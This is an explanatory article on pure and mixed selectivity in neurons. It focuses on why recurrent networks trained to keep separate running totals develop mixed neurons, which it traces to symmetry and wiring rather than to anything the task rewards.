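# Mixed and Pure Selectivity in Artificial Neurons: Why Mixing Emerges Without an Incentive, and What It Is Good For

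## What pure and mixed selectivity are

Each neuron in an artificial neural network produces one number, its activity, for each input to the network. A neuron's selectivity is the way its activity depends on the quantities that matter for the network's task. Selectivity is pure if the activity depends on only one of these quantities and mixed if it depends on several. The distinction comes from neuroscience, where researchers record single cells while an animal performs a task, and it applies to artificial networks with little change.

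Those quantities, which the network must track or report, are the task variables. The smallest useful case has two, a and b, each either 0 or 1. Here, a represents whether a light is on and b whether a tone is sounding. Together they make four conditions, and the table gives the activity of four neurons in each.

| Condition | Neuron 1: a | Neuron 2: b | Neuron 3: a + b | Neuron 4: ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
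| Neither (a = 0, b = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light only (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tone only (a = 0, b = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both (a = 1, b = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 have **pure selectivity** because the activity of each depends on only one task variable. The form of the dependence does not matter, so a neuron with activity 1 − a would also have pure selectivity. Neuron 3 has **linear mixed selectivity** because its activity is a weighted sum of more than one task variable, here two variables with weights of 1. Neuron 4 has **nonlinear mixed selectivity** because its activity depends on both variables in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce.

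If a neuron's activity is a weighted sum of a and b, with or without an added constant, its activities for "neither" and "both" must add up to the same total as its activities for "light only" and "tone only", because a and b each appear once in each total. This is true of neuron 3 (0 + 2 = 1 + 1) but not of neuron 4 (0 + 1 ≠ 0 + 0), because switching the light on changes neuron 4's activity only if the tone is already sounding.

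*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives these definitions for biological neurons, with two conditions. The variables must be statistically independent, and the neuron must respond consistently each time a combination recurs, so mixed neurons are not simply erratic. They are still hard to interpret one at a time. An activity of 1 in neuron 3 could mean the light or the tone, and you have to look at another neuron to tell which.

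### Measuring selectivity

Experimenters do not know a neuron's formula in advance. They have noisy activities from repeated trials, and they fit a regression to them:

r = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

Here r is the neuron's activity, c₁ and c₂ are the main effects of the two variables, and c₃ is their interaction. Fitting this equation to the table gives c₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere for neuron 1, c₁ = c₂ = 1 for neuron 3, and c₃ = 1 alone for neuron 4. With real data, the classification depends on which coefficients differ significantly from zero. In the procedure Tye and colleagues describe, a neuron has pure selectivity if one variable is significant and linear mixed selectivity if several are. If adding products of variables significantly improves the prediction of activity on trials held out from the fit, the neuron is classified as nonlinear mixed.

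Leaving out the product term can be badly misleading. The best weighted sum for neuron 4 is −¼ + a/2 + b/2, which accounts for two thirds of the variance in the neuron's activity across the four conditions. An experimenter who fitted only main effects would classify neuron 4 as linearly mixed and consider the fit decent.

Neuroscientists often run the test as an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which is closely related to regression. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, recorded from two monkeys that had to remember where a square appeared on a screen and, three seconds later, judge whether a second square appeared in the same place. The two factors were the location of the square and whether it came first or second in the trial. A neuron with one significant main effect and no interaction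 counted as pure, one with two main effects and no interaction as linear mixed, and any neuron with a significant interaction as nonlinear mixed, whatever its main effects. By these criteria, 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%) were nonlinear mixed. The significance threshold was 0.05, so about 5% of neurons would be classed as nonlinear mixed by chance even if no interactions existed, which is roughly the parietal figure.

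The same test gives a very different result in a simulated network of 1,000 neurons whose internal connections were random and fixed, not trained to mix anything. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 99.9% of these neurons showed a significant interaction between two task variables. That number also calls for caution, because significance depends on the noise and the number of trials as well as the size of the effect, so a weak interaction can pass the test if the data are clean enough.

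Whether a neuron counts as pure or mixed depends on the variables the experimenter chose. If the task variable were total stimulation, s = a + b, Neuron 3 would be pure. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, give a more natural example: a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward is mixed with respect to those two variables, but may be unmixed with respect to the value of the action. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, also point out that some apparently pure neurons may be mixed neurons that nobody has tested with enough variables.

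The variables must also vary independently. If the light and the tone always came on together, only the first and last rows of the table would occur, and neurons 1, 2 and 4 would have identical records. This problem is very common in freely moving animals, because their speed, position and heading are correlated. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding selective neurons in calcium recordings, attributed about 40% of apparent cases of mixed selectivity to correlations among the behavioural variables. The problem is easier to avoid in artificial networks, because whoever trains the network can choose the inputs.

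### Encoders, decoders and activity space

A small circuit can produce all four neurons. The signals a and b each have their own **encoder**, a vector of weights that sets how strongly the signal drives each neuron. Each neuron sums its inputs and applies an **activation function**, a fixed rule that turns the sum into an activity. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

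The table results from giving a the encoder (1, 0, 1, 1) and b the encoder (0, 1, 1, 1), subtracting 1 from neuron 4's sum, and applying the ReLU. An encoder's **support** is the set of neurons on which it has non-zero weights, so a has the support {1, 3, 4} and b has {2, 3, 4}. The mixed neurons are those in both supports, neurons 3 and 4. They receive the same sum, a + b, and differ only in neuron 4's threshold.

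An activation function can make a weighted sum nonlinear even without a threshold. With weights 1 and −1, a ReLU neuron computes max(a − b, 0), which is 1 for "light only" and 0 in the other three conditions, so it fails the same check as neuron 4. So a ReLU neuron that only adds its weighted inputs may, strictly speaking, be nonlinear mixed. This matters for the networks in *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fanthomme and Monasson, 2020), which keep running totals of several signals. Each ReLU neuron's activity in these networks is a weighted sum of the totals, cut off at zero.

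A **decoder** is the vector of weights by which the network reads one output from its neurons as a weighted sum. The decoder (1, 0, 0, 0) recovers a from the table. So does (0, −1, 1, 0), which subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 3, so a mixed neuron can be useful for reporting a single variable. A **linear readout** is a downstream unit that receives only such a weighted sum, possibly followed by a threshold. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) uses it as a conservative measure of what the rest of a circuit can get out of a population, because a single unit can carry out the operation.

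A readout's abilities depend on how the conditions are positioned relative to one another in **activity space**, which has one axis per neuron. Each row of the table is a point in that space. With only neurons 1 and 2, the space is a plane and the four conditions are the corners of a square with sides of length 1. We can replace these two neurons with another pair whose activities are (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2.

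| Condition | Pure pair | Rotated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Light only | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Tone only | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Both new neurons are linear mixed, but the four points still form a square with sides of length 1, turned by 45 degrees. This is a **rotation**, a change of axes that keeps all distances and angles but changes what each neuron responds to. Decoder weights of (0.71, −0.71) now recover a, and weights of (0.71, 0.71) recover b, with no error in any condition. Tye and colleagues accordingly treat pure and linear mixed codes as equivalent for a linear readout. This is exactly right for rotations, but a lopsided mixture, such as a + b paired with a + 2b, shears the square into a thin parallelogram, and the decoders need larger weights to undo it.

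Nonlinear mixing can increase the number of dimensions that the conditions span, which no rotation can do. When the activities of neurons 1, 2 and 3 are plotted on three axes, the four conditions lie in a plane. If neuron 4 replaces neuron 3, the "both" condition lies outside the plane of the other three, and the four points form the corners of a tetrahedron.

Each column of the table can also be read as a point representing one neuron, with the neuron's two main effects as coordinates. Neuron 1 is at (1, 0), neuron 2 at (0, 1) and neuron 3 at (1, 1). The direction from the origin to a neuron's point is its **tuning direction**, the direction in the space of task variables along which its activity changes. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) explains that in this selectivity space, pure neurons cluster along the single variables, while mixed neurons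 without any structure form one round cloud. Two networks can therefore have the same arrangement of conditions in activity space but different arrangements of neurons in selectivity space, and the arrangement of neurons determines whether a network is pure or mixed.

### Where the term came from

Tye and colleagues trace pure selectivity to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, whose work on the visual cortex described cells that fired to single features. Most theories of the cortex long assumed neurons of this kind, but the assumption fitted poorly with the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and flexible behaviour. According to Fusi and colleagues, training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell served only one task, the animal would run out of cells after two or three tasks.

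The usual citation for the term "mixed selectivity" is Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, an analysis of recordings from prefrontal neurons. Several of the same researchers had already used the term in a modelling paper, Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010), *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*, where they observed that neurons with random connections easily acquire mixed selectivity. Not everyone welcomed the idea, and one of the neuroscientists behind the 2024 article recalls an accusation, at a major meeting, of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

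In neural network theory, mixed selectivity is much older than its name. Tye and colleagues trace it back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning machine whose original version had an intermediate layer of neurons with random connections to the inputs. Those neurons combined several inputs, and the machine needed them to distinguish patterns that a linear readout could not otherwise separate. Tye and colleagues also note that the standard artificial neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of signals from many other neurons, so mixing is almost unavoidable if those signals differ.

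### What it means for a task to give no incentive

Even if mixing is almost unavoidable, it still needs explaining, because training can remove it. A network learns by adjusting its weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from their targets. Training can push any weight towards zero, and a neuron whose weights from b are all zero is pure. Whether training favours or discourages this depends on the loss.

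An **incentive to mix** is a term in the loss, or a requirement of the task, that a mixed code satisfies better than a pure one. Suppose the network must output the product ab as a weighted sum of its neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 can't produce it, because any weighted sum of them is a weighted sum of a and b, and ab is not. Some neuron has to mix a and b nonlinearly, so it is no surprise to find one after training.

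Suppose instead that the network must output a and b separately, and that the loss is the squared error on a plus the squared error on b. The pure pair, the rotated pair and every pair in between can reach a loss of zero, because neurons with activities a cos θ + b sin θ and b cos θ − a sin θ allow perfect decoding of both variables for any angle θ. The neurons are pure only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Since the loss is the same at every angle, it cannot select one angle over another. Fanthomme and Monasson trained their networks on a loss of this kind, with one squared error per signal, found mixed neurons throughout, and remarked that the network "lacks any explicit incentive" to exploit them.

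Having no explicit incentive to mix means that neither the loss nor the task rewards mixing. Constraints may still favor one solution over another. For instance, the rotated pair needs an activity of −0.71 in one condition, which a neuron that can only be silent or active cannot produce. Tye and colleagues note that pure neurons consume less energy when activity has to be positive, which would be an incentive against mixing if the loss penalized activity. The starting weights, wiring and learning procedure can also affect which solution a network reaches.

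The question also matters for how researchers interpret mixed neurons. If mixing appears even in tasks that don't reward it, finding a mixed neuron is by itself poor evidence that the mixing serves a purpose, even if mixed selectivity is central to complex behaviour, as Fusi and colleagues argue it may be. The same problem arises for polysemantic neurons, as interpretability researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated features. These neurons can appear even when a network is wide enough to give every feature its own direction, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that their responses alone do not establish the source of the mixing.

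## A network trained only to add up separate signals

Mixing without an incentive is easier to look for in a task simple enough that you can write down everything it requires. Fanthomme and Monasson (preprint 2020; *Neural Computation*, 2021) trained recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another and activity carries over from one moment to the next, to keep several running totals at once, one for each incoming signal. Neuroscientists have studied circuits that keep running totals for decades, often with the eye-movement system of fish in mind. The task is useful here because the totals are unrelated to one another.

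### The network and the task

The network has n neurons and D input signals, with D much smaller than n. At each time step t, signal c supplies one number, x_c(t). The network multiplies this number by the signal's encoder e_c and adds the result to h(t − 1), the list of all n activities from the step before. A matrix W, which holds the weights of the connections between neurons, then multiplies the sum:

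v(t) = W [h(t − 1) + x₁(t)e₁ + … + x_D(t)e_D]

h(t) = f(v(t))

The vector v(t) is the **current**, the total input to each neuron, and f is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. All activities start at zero. Output c is y_c(t) = d_c · h(t), where d_c is its decoder and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

Output c should match a total of signal c in which older inputs count for less:

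Y_c(t) = s_c [γ_c x_c(t) + γ_c² x_c(t − 1) + γ_c³ x_c(t − 2) + …]

The target is easier to follow as an update rule for the total, Y_c(t) = γ_c [Y_c(t − 1) + s_c x_c(t)], where the decay γ_c lies between 0 and 1 and s_c is a fixed scale. With γ = 0.9, s = 1 and inputs of 1, 0 and 1, the total is 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.9 × (0.81 + 1) = 1.629. The decay limits the memory to recent inputs and helps keep training stable.

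Fanthomme and Monasson drew the encoders and decoders at random, with weights on every neuron, scaled them to length 1 and kept them fixed, so that gradient descent changed only W. The inputs were random noise. In the main experiments, the networks had 1,000 neurons and were trained on sequences of ten steps. Training the encoders and decoders as well did not change how the networks represented the totals.

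### What the loss rewards

The loss is the squared error, summed over signals and time steps and averaged over input sequences:

L = ⟨ Σ_c Σ_t [y_c(t) − Y_c(t)]² ⟩

Each term in the loss contains one output and one target, which depends on only one signal. The loss contains no product, comparison or sum of two totals. D separate networks, each with one signal and a share of the neurons, could therefore perform the whole task. The loss also has no penalty on activity or on the number of neurons in use, which might have encouraged the network to share neurons between signals.

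The random decoders do not force the neurons to mix, even though every decoder has weights on every neuron. A small example with linear units, whose activity equals their current, shows this. It has four neurons and two signals, with decoders d₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and d₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1).

| Neuron | Activity in a pure network | Activity in a mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y₁ | (Y₁ + Y₂)/2 |
| 2 | Y₁ | (Y₁ − Y₂)/2 |
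| 3 | Y₂ | (Y₁ + Y₂)/2 |
| 4 | −Y₂ | (Y₁ − Y₂)/2 |

In the pure network, the first decoder gives ½(Y₁ + Y₁ + Y₂ − Y₂) = Y₁ and the second gives ½(Y₁ − Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₂) = Y₂. The mixed network gives the same two outputs. For almost any pair of encoders, there is a matrix W that maintains either arrangement from step to step, so both networks have exactly zero loss.

### Linear units: one direction per total

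With linear units, Fanthomme and Monasson could solve the problem exactly. When there is only one signal, an input that arrived q − 1 steps ago has passed through W q times, so the output contains that input multiplied by d · W^q e. In the target, the same input is multiplied by sγ^q. The loss is zero when these two factors are equal for every q up to the length of the training sequences. If they are equal for all q, the network can add up sequences of any length.

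A matrix that meets these conditions must have γ as one of its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. Any other non-zero eigenvalue must cancel out of the output. The simplest such matrix has rank 1, which means that it sends every state to a multiple of a single vector l:

W = σ l rᵀ

The vector r sets which multiple, and σ sets the overall strength. Two conditions determine the rest. The existing total must shrink by the right factor at each step, so σ(r · l) = γ, and a new input must add the right amount, so σ(d · l)(r · e) = sγ. The state is then always proportional to the total: h(t) = Y(t) l / (d · l).

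Gradient descent finds this solution. If W starts at zero, the updates can only build it out of combinations of e and d, so its rank never exceeds 2. With this start, training on sequences of three steps was enough to produce a network that handled any length. If W starts with small random values, one eigenvalue changes significantly during training and the others hardly move.

With D signals, W becomes a sum of D such rank-1 pieces, σ_c l_c r_cᵀ, and has rank D. Each piece must satisfy the two conditions above for its own signal. Three further conditions, for every pair of different signals c and k, keep the totals apart:

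- r_c · e_k = 0, so that signal k does not enter total c;
- r_c · l_k = 0, so that total k does not leak into total c at the next step;
- d_c · l_k = 0, so that output c does not pick up total k.

The state is then a weighted sum of the D running totals:

h(t) = a₁Y₁(t) l₁ + … + a_D Y_D(t) l_D, with a_c = 1/(d_c · l_c)

The activity of neuron i is therefore also a weighted sum of the totals, and its weight for total c is a_c times the i-th entry of l_c. The neuron is pure if only one of these weights is nonzero, and linear mixed if several are. The conditions apply to whole vectors and leave the individual entries largely free. With 1,000 neurons and two signals, it is equally easy to satisfy all the conditions with l₁ and l₂ confined to separate halves of the network or with both spread over every neuron, and training produced the second arrangement.

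### ReLU units with one signal

A ReLU neuron can't have negative activity, so the state can no longer be proportional to a total that changes sign. The trained networks got around this by dividing their neurons into two groups:

h(t) = max(Y(t), 0) L₊ + max(−Y(t), 0) L₋

Neurons with non-zero entries in L₊ are active when the total is positive, and those with non-zero entries in L₋ are active when it is negative. Across ten training runs, only about 5% of neurons fell outside these two groups, being either always silent or active for both signs. Those active for both signs never responded strongly and seemed to contribute nothing relevant to the output.

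The current is simpler than the activity. It is proportional to the total, v(t) = Y(t) L, where L = We/(sγ). A neuron whose entry in L is positive belongs to the first group, and one whose entry is negative belongs to the second. For the arrangement to last, W must satisfy

W L₊ = −W L₋ = We/s

If the total is positive, the state is Y L₊, which W turns into (Y/s)We. A new input x adds xWe, and the sum, (Y/s + x)We, is exactly L times the updated total. If the total is negative, the state is −Y L₋, which W also turns into (Y/s)We, so the same update works. The measured currents matched these relations very closely.

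The learned W again had one dominant singular value. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions, so W was effectively rank one. When γ is close to 1, the dominant value must be at least about 2 max(s, 1), and training ended close to this bound except for scales near 1. Fanthomme and Monasson connect this with a conjecture that gradient descent tends to find weight matrices of small overall size. They also found that l nearly matched the decoder d. Since a random decoder has weights on every neuron, almost every neuron takes part in representing the total.

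With one signal there is only one task variable, so all these neurons are pure. Mixing becomes possible when the same kind of network has to keep two totals.

### ReLU units with several signals

There is no exact solution here, and the evidence comes from networks that Fanthomme and Monasson trained with D = 2, 3 and 4. They found the same simple currents as before. The current is a combination of D fixed vectors, and the coefficients of that combination are weighted sums of the running totals. Each neuron's activity is therefore

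h_i = max(u_i · Y, 0)

where Y = (Y₁, …, Y_D) is the list of totals and u_i is the neuron's tuning direction. The neuron is active when the totals lie on one side of a boundary through the origin, and silent on the other side.

Measurements of the trained networks support this description. In each of four training runs with three signals, W had exactly three singular values well above the rest. In networks with two signals, the coefficients depended linearly on the two totals and did not depend on which inputs had produced them. This held over 256 test sequences of 200 steps each, twenty times as long as the training sequences.

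The third measurement is how much current falls outside the D-dimensional space spanned by the main directions of W. In networks of 1,000 neurons, Fanthomme and Monasson divided the average length of the part outside this space by the average length of the part inside it.

| Units and training loss | 1 signal | 2 signals | 3 signals | 5 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, squared error | 0.013 | 0.013 | – | – |
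| ReLU, proxy loss | 0.016 | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| Sigmoidal, squared error | 0.056 | 0.334 | – | – |
| Sigmoidal, proxy loss | 0.032 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| Chance, √(n/D − 1) | 31.6 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 14.1 |

The proxy loss is a second training objective that Fanthomme and Monasson built from the conditions for linear currents, such as those in the one-signal case. The proxy-loss rows show that networks with linear currents can work well, but this loss rewards such currents directly. The rows for the ordinary squared error are therefore better evidence of what training does by itself.

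The chance value is a weak baseline because it assumes that the current spreads equally over all 1,000 dimensions, which is unlikely for a network driven by two signals. Under a much stricter baseline, in which the current spreads equally over just three dimensions, the ratio for two signals would be 0.71, and every measured value is less than half of that. The fit is excellent for ReLU networks but only moderate for sigmoidal ones, whose activity rises smoothly from 0 and levels off at 1. The sigmoidal networks also had an easier task, with decays of about 0.8 instead of 0.99, and worked only while the totals stayed within the range they were trained on.

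W does not always have rank D, either. When Fanthomme and Monasson forced each neuron's outgoing connections to have the same sign, as neuroscientists observe in real neurons, W gained one extra large singular value. The extra component barely affected the outputs and seemed to only satisfy the sign constraint.

### One neuron by hand

In a network with two signals, a ReLU neuron with tuning direction u = (0.8, 0.6) has the current 0.8Y₁ + 0.6Y₂.

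| Totals (Y₁, Y₂) | Current | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −1.4 | 0 |

The activities for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 1.4 and those for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to 0.2, so the neuron is nonlinear mixed. The regression equation for measuring selectivity, with Y₁ and Y₂ in place of a and b, gives

activity = 0.4 + 0.4Y₁ + 0.3Y₂ + 0.3Y₁Y₂

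The interaction is as large as the main effect of Y₂. The current itself is linear mixed (1.4 − 1.4 = 0.2 − 0.2).

The classification also depends on which totals the experimenter tests. At (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), this neuron's activities are 0, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.4. Because 0 + 1.4 = 0.8 + 0.6, an experimenter who tested no negative totals would call the neuron linear mixed. A neuron with u = (1, 0) is pure under either set of conditions because its activity, max(Y₁, 0), doesn't depend on Y₂.

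The network doesn't need the interaction for this task. If three more neurons have tuning directions (−0.8, −0.6), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), the decoder (0.8, −0.8, −0.6, 0.6) recovers Y₁ exactly, because subtracting the activities of two neurons with opposite directions undoes the ReLU. Four pure neurons, with activities max(±Y₁, 0) and max(±Y₂, 0), work equally well. The nonlinear part can be useful for other tasks. Fanthomme and Monasson reused a trained network for a task that combines signals, but the training did not include that task.

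### How the tuning directions spread out

With two signals, a neuron's tuning direction is an angle. The neuron is pure at 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and mixed at any other angle. Fanthomme and Monasson collected the angles of all 1,000 neurons over 16 training runs. In ReLU networks, the angles were spread evenly around the circle. With an even spread, about 11% of neurons are within 5 degrees of a pure direction, and an experimenter with noisy recordings might call some of these pure. The remaining 89% respond appreciably to both totals.

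In sigmoidal networks, the angles instead had clear peaks at multiples of 90 degrees. These networks still contained mixed neurons, but they had more nearly pure ones than an even spread would produce. Both kinds of network had the same sort of task and one squared error per signal, so the choice of activation function alone can push neurons towards or away from purity. Fanthomme and Monasson had no explanation for the peaks but suggested that they might come from the learning process.

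A later result is consistent with this. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer and no recurrence. Networks with tanh units, which level off at both ends like sigmoidal units, tended to take on the structure of the target outputs. ReLU networks kept more of the structure of the inputs, because their neurons specialised for different regions of the input space. If this carries over to recurrent networks, sigmoidal neurons would line up with the separate outputs, producing the peaks, while different ReLU neurons would specialise for different regions of the space of totals. This explanation seems plausible enough to merit a direct test on the integration task itself.

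### How far the result reaches

Fanthomme and Monasson name three limits of their analysis. They did not show that the linear-current scheme is the only possible one, and they lack a rigorous account of when networks can achieve it and how accurately. They also considered only a few signals in a large network, so how many totals n nonlinear neurons can hold remains unknown. Adding more signals could change the selectivity as well as the accuracy, since the freedom to use either pure or mixed solutions depends on having many more neurons than signals.

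Linear networks can also compute a fading total in other ways. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) works out how gradient descent learns a single fading total when it trains the encoder and decoder along with W. From small starting weights, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and moves to the value that the decay requires, much as Fanthomme and Monasson found. From larger starting weights, the network can instead combine the many rates of decay already present in its random connections, and W hardly changes. The paper also constructs a chain, in which each neuron passes its activity to the next, whose error shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer. The low-dimensional solution therefore depends as much on the starting weights and gradient descent as on the task.

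The components of W with small singular values may matter more than the original experiments suggest. In Fanthomme and Monasson's account, they can be present without affecting the state. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained agents to find a reward on a track by adding up their own speed, then rebuilt W from only its strongest components. With five components, the agents got more than 75% of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but they needed at least 224 to pass 99%. To stop accurately at unfamiliar speeds, they needed more than 128. The weak components corrected errors in the estimate of position. Individual neurons typically mixed position and speed, but the task is a poorer test of mixing without an incentive, because the agent must use its estimate to decide whether to stop or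 go.

Langdon and Engel (2025) proved in *Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity* that when a population's activity occupies few dimensions, its neurons fall into a small number of distinct types, and that random mixing arises only when the activity is high-dimensional. This is compatible with the integration networks, which have D-dimensional currents and evenly spread tuning, because the theorem concerns activity after the nonlinearity and does not hold for currents. Each ReLU neuron's activity bends along its own boundary in the plane of totals, so if all the boundaries differ, no neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the others', and 1,000 neurons span 1,000 dimensions. Most of these dimensions contain almost no variance. For two independent Gaussian totals of equal variance and evenly spread angles, two dimensions hold about 73% of the variance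 and five hold about 99%. Carandini and Harris, with colleagues, have described a solvable recurrent network that also combines low-dimensional dynamics with activity that spans many dimensions.

Low-dimensional dynamics therefore do not determine whether neurons are pure or mixed. *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks* (Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for spiking networks, in which differently wired circuits can produce equivalent dynamics. A commentary on that paper, *Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity* (2026), notes that single-neuron selectivity in these models ranges from ordered to fully random. In the integration networks, mixing depends on the input and output wiring. It disappeared when Fanthomme and Monasson gave each signal a separate group of neurons for both its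 encoder and its decoder.

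## Why unstructured inputs and outputs lead to mixed neurons

Fanthomme and Monasson argue that their integration networks become mixed because mixed solutions are "much more likely than pure representations" when the encoders and decoders have no structure of their own. Their explanation is that pure and mixed networks have the same loss, and almost all the networks with that loss are mixed. For linear networks, algebra can settle both claims.

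### Rotating a linear network

Let Q be a rotation of activity space, written as an n × n matrix. Its transpose Qᵀ turns everything back, so QᵀQ changes nothing. Take any linear network that keeps running totals, and replace W with QWQᵀ, each encoder e_c with Qe_c and each decoder d_c with Qd_c. If the old state at the previous step was h(t − 1) and the new one is Qh(t − 1), then

new h(t) = QWQᵀ[Qh(t − 1) + x₁(t)Qe₁ + … + x_D(t)Qe_D] = Qh(t)

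new y_c(t) = (Qd_c) · (Qh(t)) = d_c · h(t) = y_c(t)

All activities start at zero, so the relation holds at every step. The outputs and the loss stay the same. But each new neuron's activity is a weighted sum of all the old activities, so almost any Q turns a network of pure neurons into a network of mixed ones.

Gradient descent has the same symmetry. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) describes how, in feedforward linear networks, rotating the hidden layers leaves the output unchanged and rotates the gradient together with the weights. Two networks that start as rotated copies of each other therefore remain so throughout training.

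Fanthomme and Monasson kept their encoders and decoders fixed, so rotating a solution gives a solution for a different network, one whose encoders and decoders are rotated too. They drew these vectors from a distribution with no preferred direction, so any set of encoders and decoders is as probable as a rotated copy of it. If W starts at zero, which no rotation alters, training is therefore as likely to produce a given solution as a rotated copy of it, and does not favor the axes that correspond to single neurons.

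When n is large, each neuron's weights for the D totals therefore behave like a random draw from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. If the vectors a_c l_c (the directions along which the state moves as each total changes) are perpendicular and equally long, the distribution is round and the tuning directions are spread evenly. With two totals, if one vector is twice as long as the other, the distribution is lopsided, but the share of neurons within 5 degrees of a pure direction rises only from 11% to 14%.

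### Counting pure and mixed solutions

With 1,000 linear neurons and two signals, the state depends on 2,000 tuning weights, two for each neuron. The outputs impose four conditions on these weights, because each decoder must recover its own total with weight 1 and the other total with weight 0. This leaves 1,996 degrees of freedom. If every neuron is pure, half of the tuning weights are zero and the other 1,000 must meet the same four conditions, which leaves only 996 degrees of freedom. The pure solutions therefore take up no volume among all the solutions, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. This holds even though there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign neurons to signals, because any finite number of lines also takes up no area.

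Exact purity thus has probability zero. Experimenters couldn't detect it in noisy recordings, so it is more useful to ask how many neurons come close. For two variables, the directions within 5 degrees of an axis fill four windows of 10 degrees each, or 40 of the 360 degrees. For three variables, they fill six caps on a sphere, each covering (1 − cos 5°)/2 = 0.19% of its surface.

| Task variables | Within 5 degrees of an axis | Out of 1,000 neurons | Within 10 degrees | Out of 1,000 neurons |
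|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 111 | 22.2% | 222 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 11 | 4.6% | 46 |
| 4 | 0.11% | 1 | 0.9% | 9 |

With two variables, if a neuron's weight vector is within 5 degrees of an axis, its smaller weight is less than 9% of its larger one. Within 10 degrees, the limit is 18%.

In a population of 1,000 neurons with two variables, you would therefore expect about 111 nearly pure neurons, give or take 10. Finding 300 would be evidence of a specialised class of cells, but finding 100 would not. The chance that all 1,000 come out nearly pure is about 1 in 10⁹⁵⁴. With three variables, nearly pure neurons almost disappear, but about a quarter of evenly spread neurons still barely respond to at least one variable. The rest respond appreciably to all three.

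### Giving each signal its own neurons

If the wiring causes the mixing, changing the wiring should remove it. Fanthomme and Monasson tested this on ReLU networks by dividing the neurons into D equal groups and allowing signal c to enter and leave the network only through group c. With two signals, neurons 1 to 500 carried the non-zero weights of encoder e₁ and decoder d₁, and neurons 501 to 1,000 carried those of e₂ and d₂. Training could still change every entry of W, including the connections between the groups.

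The trained W was **block-diagonal**, with strong connections within each group and essentially none between groups. The network had split into two independent integrators, and its neurons were pure.

When they then restricted only the encoders or only the decoders, mixing came back. When they kept both restrictions but let a small set of neurons carry weights for both signals, these shared neurons became mixed and the others stayed pure. None of the restrictions significantly changed the networks' final performance or the course of learning.

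This is the best evidence that the wiring is responsible for the mixing, because Fanthomme and Monasson changed the wiring and kept the task the same. The unchanged performance also suggests that the task offers no incentive to mix.

### Why separate groups stay separate

For a linear network that starts from W = 0, the block-diagonal result follows from the gradient. Suppose that the inputs have mean zero and variance 1, with no correlation between signals or between time steps. For training sequences of T steps, the loss is then a sum over every output c, every signal k and every delay q from 1 to T:

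L = Σ (T + 1 − q) [d_c · W^q e_k − target]²

The target is s_c γ_c^q if c and k are the same signal, and 0 otherwise. At W = 0, only the terms with q = 1 have a slope, because the others contain W more than once. With learning rate η, the first step of gradient descent gives

W = 2ηT (s₁γ₁ d₁e₁ᵀ + … + s_Dγ_D d_De_Dᵀ)

Each d_c e_cᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th decoder weight times the j-th encoder weight. If both vectors are zero outside group c, every row and column of the matrix outside that group is also zero, so the sum over c is block-diagonal.

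W stays block-diagonal for the rest of training. The gradient of d_c · W^q e_k with respect to W is a sum of outer products. In each one, the first vector is d_c multiplied some number of times by Wᵀ, and the second is e_k multiplied some number of times by W. A block-diagonal W never moves a vector out of its group, so output c contains nothing of any other signal k. This matches the target, so the terms with c ≠ k have no error to correct. The remaining terms have c = k, and their outer products lie inside one block, so each update is also block-diagonal.

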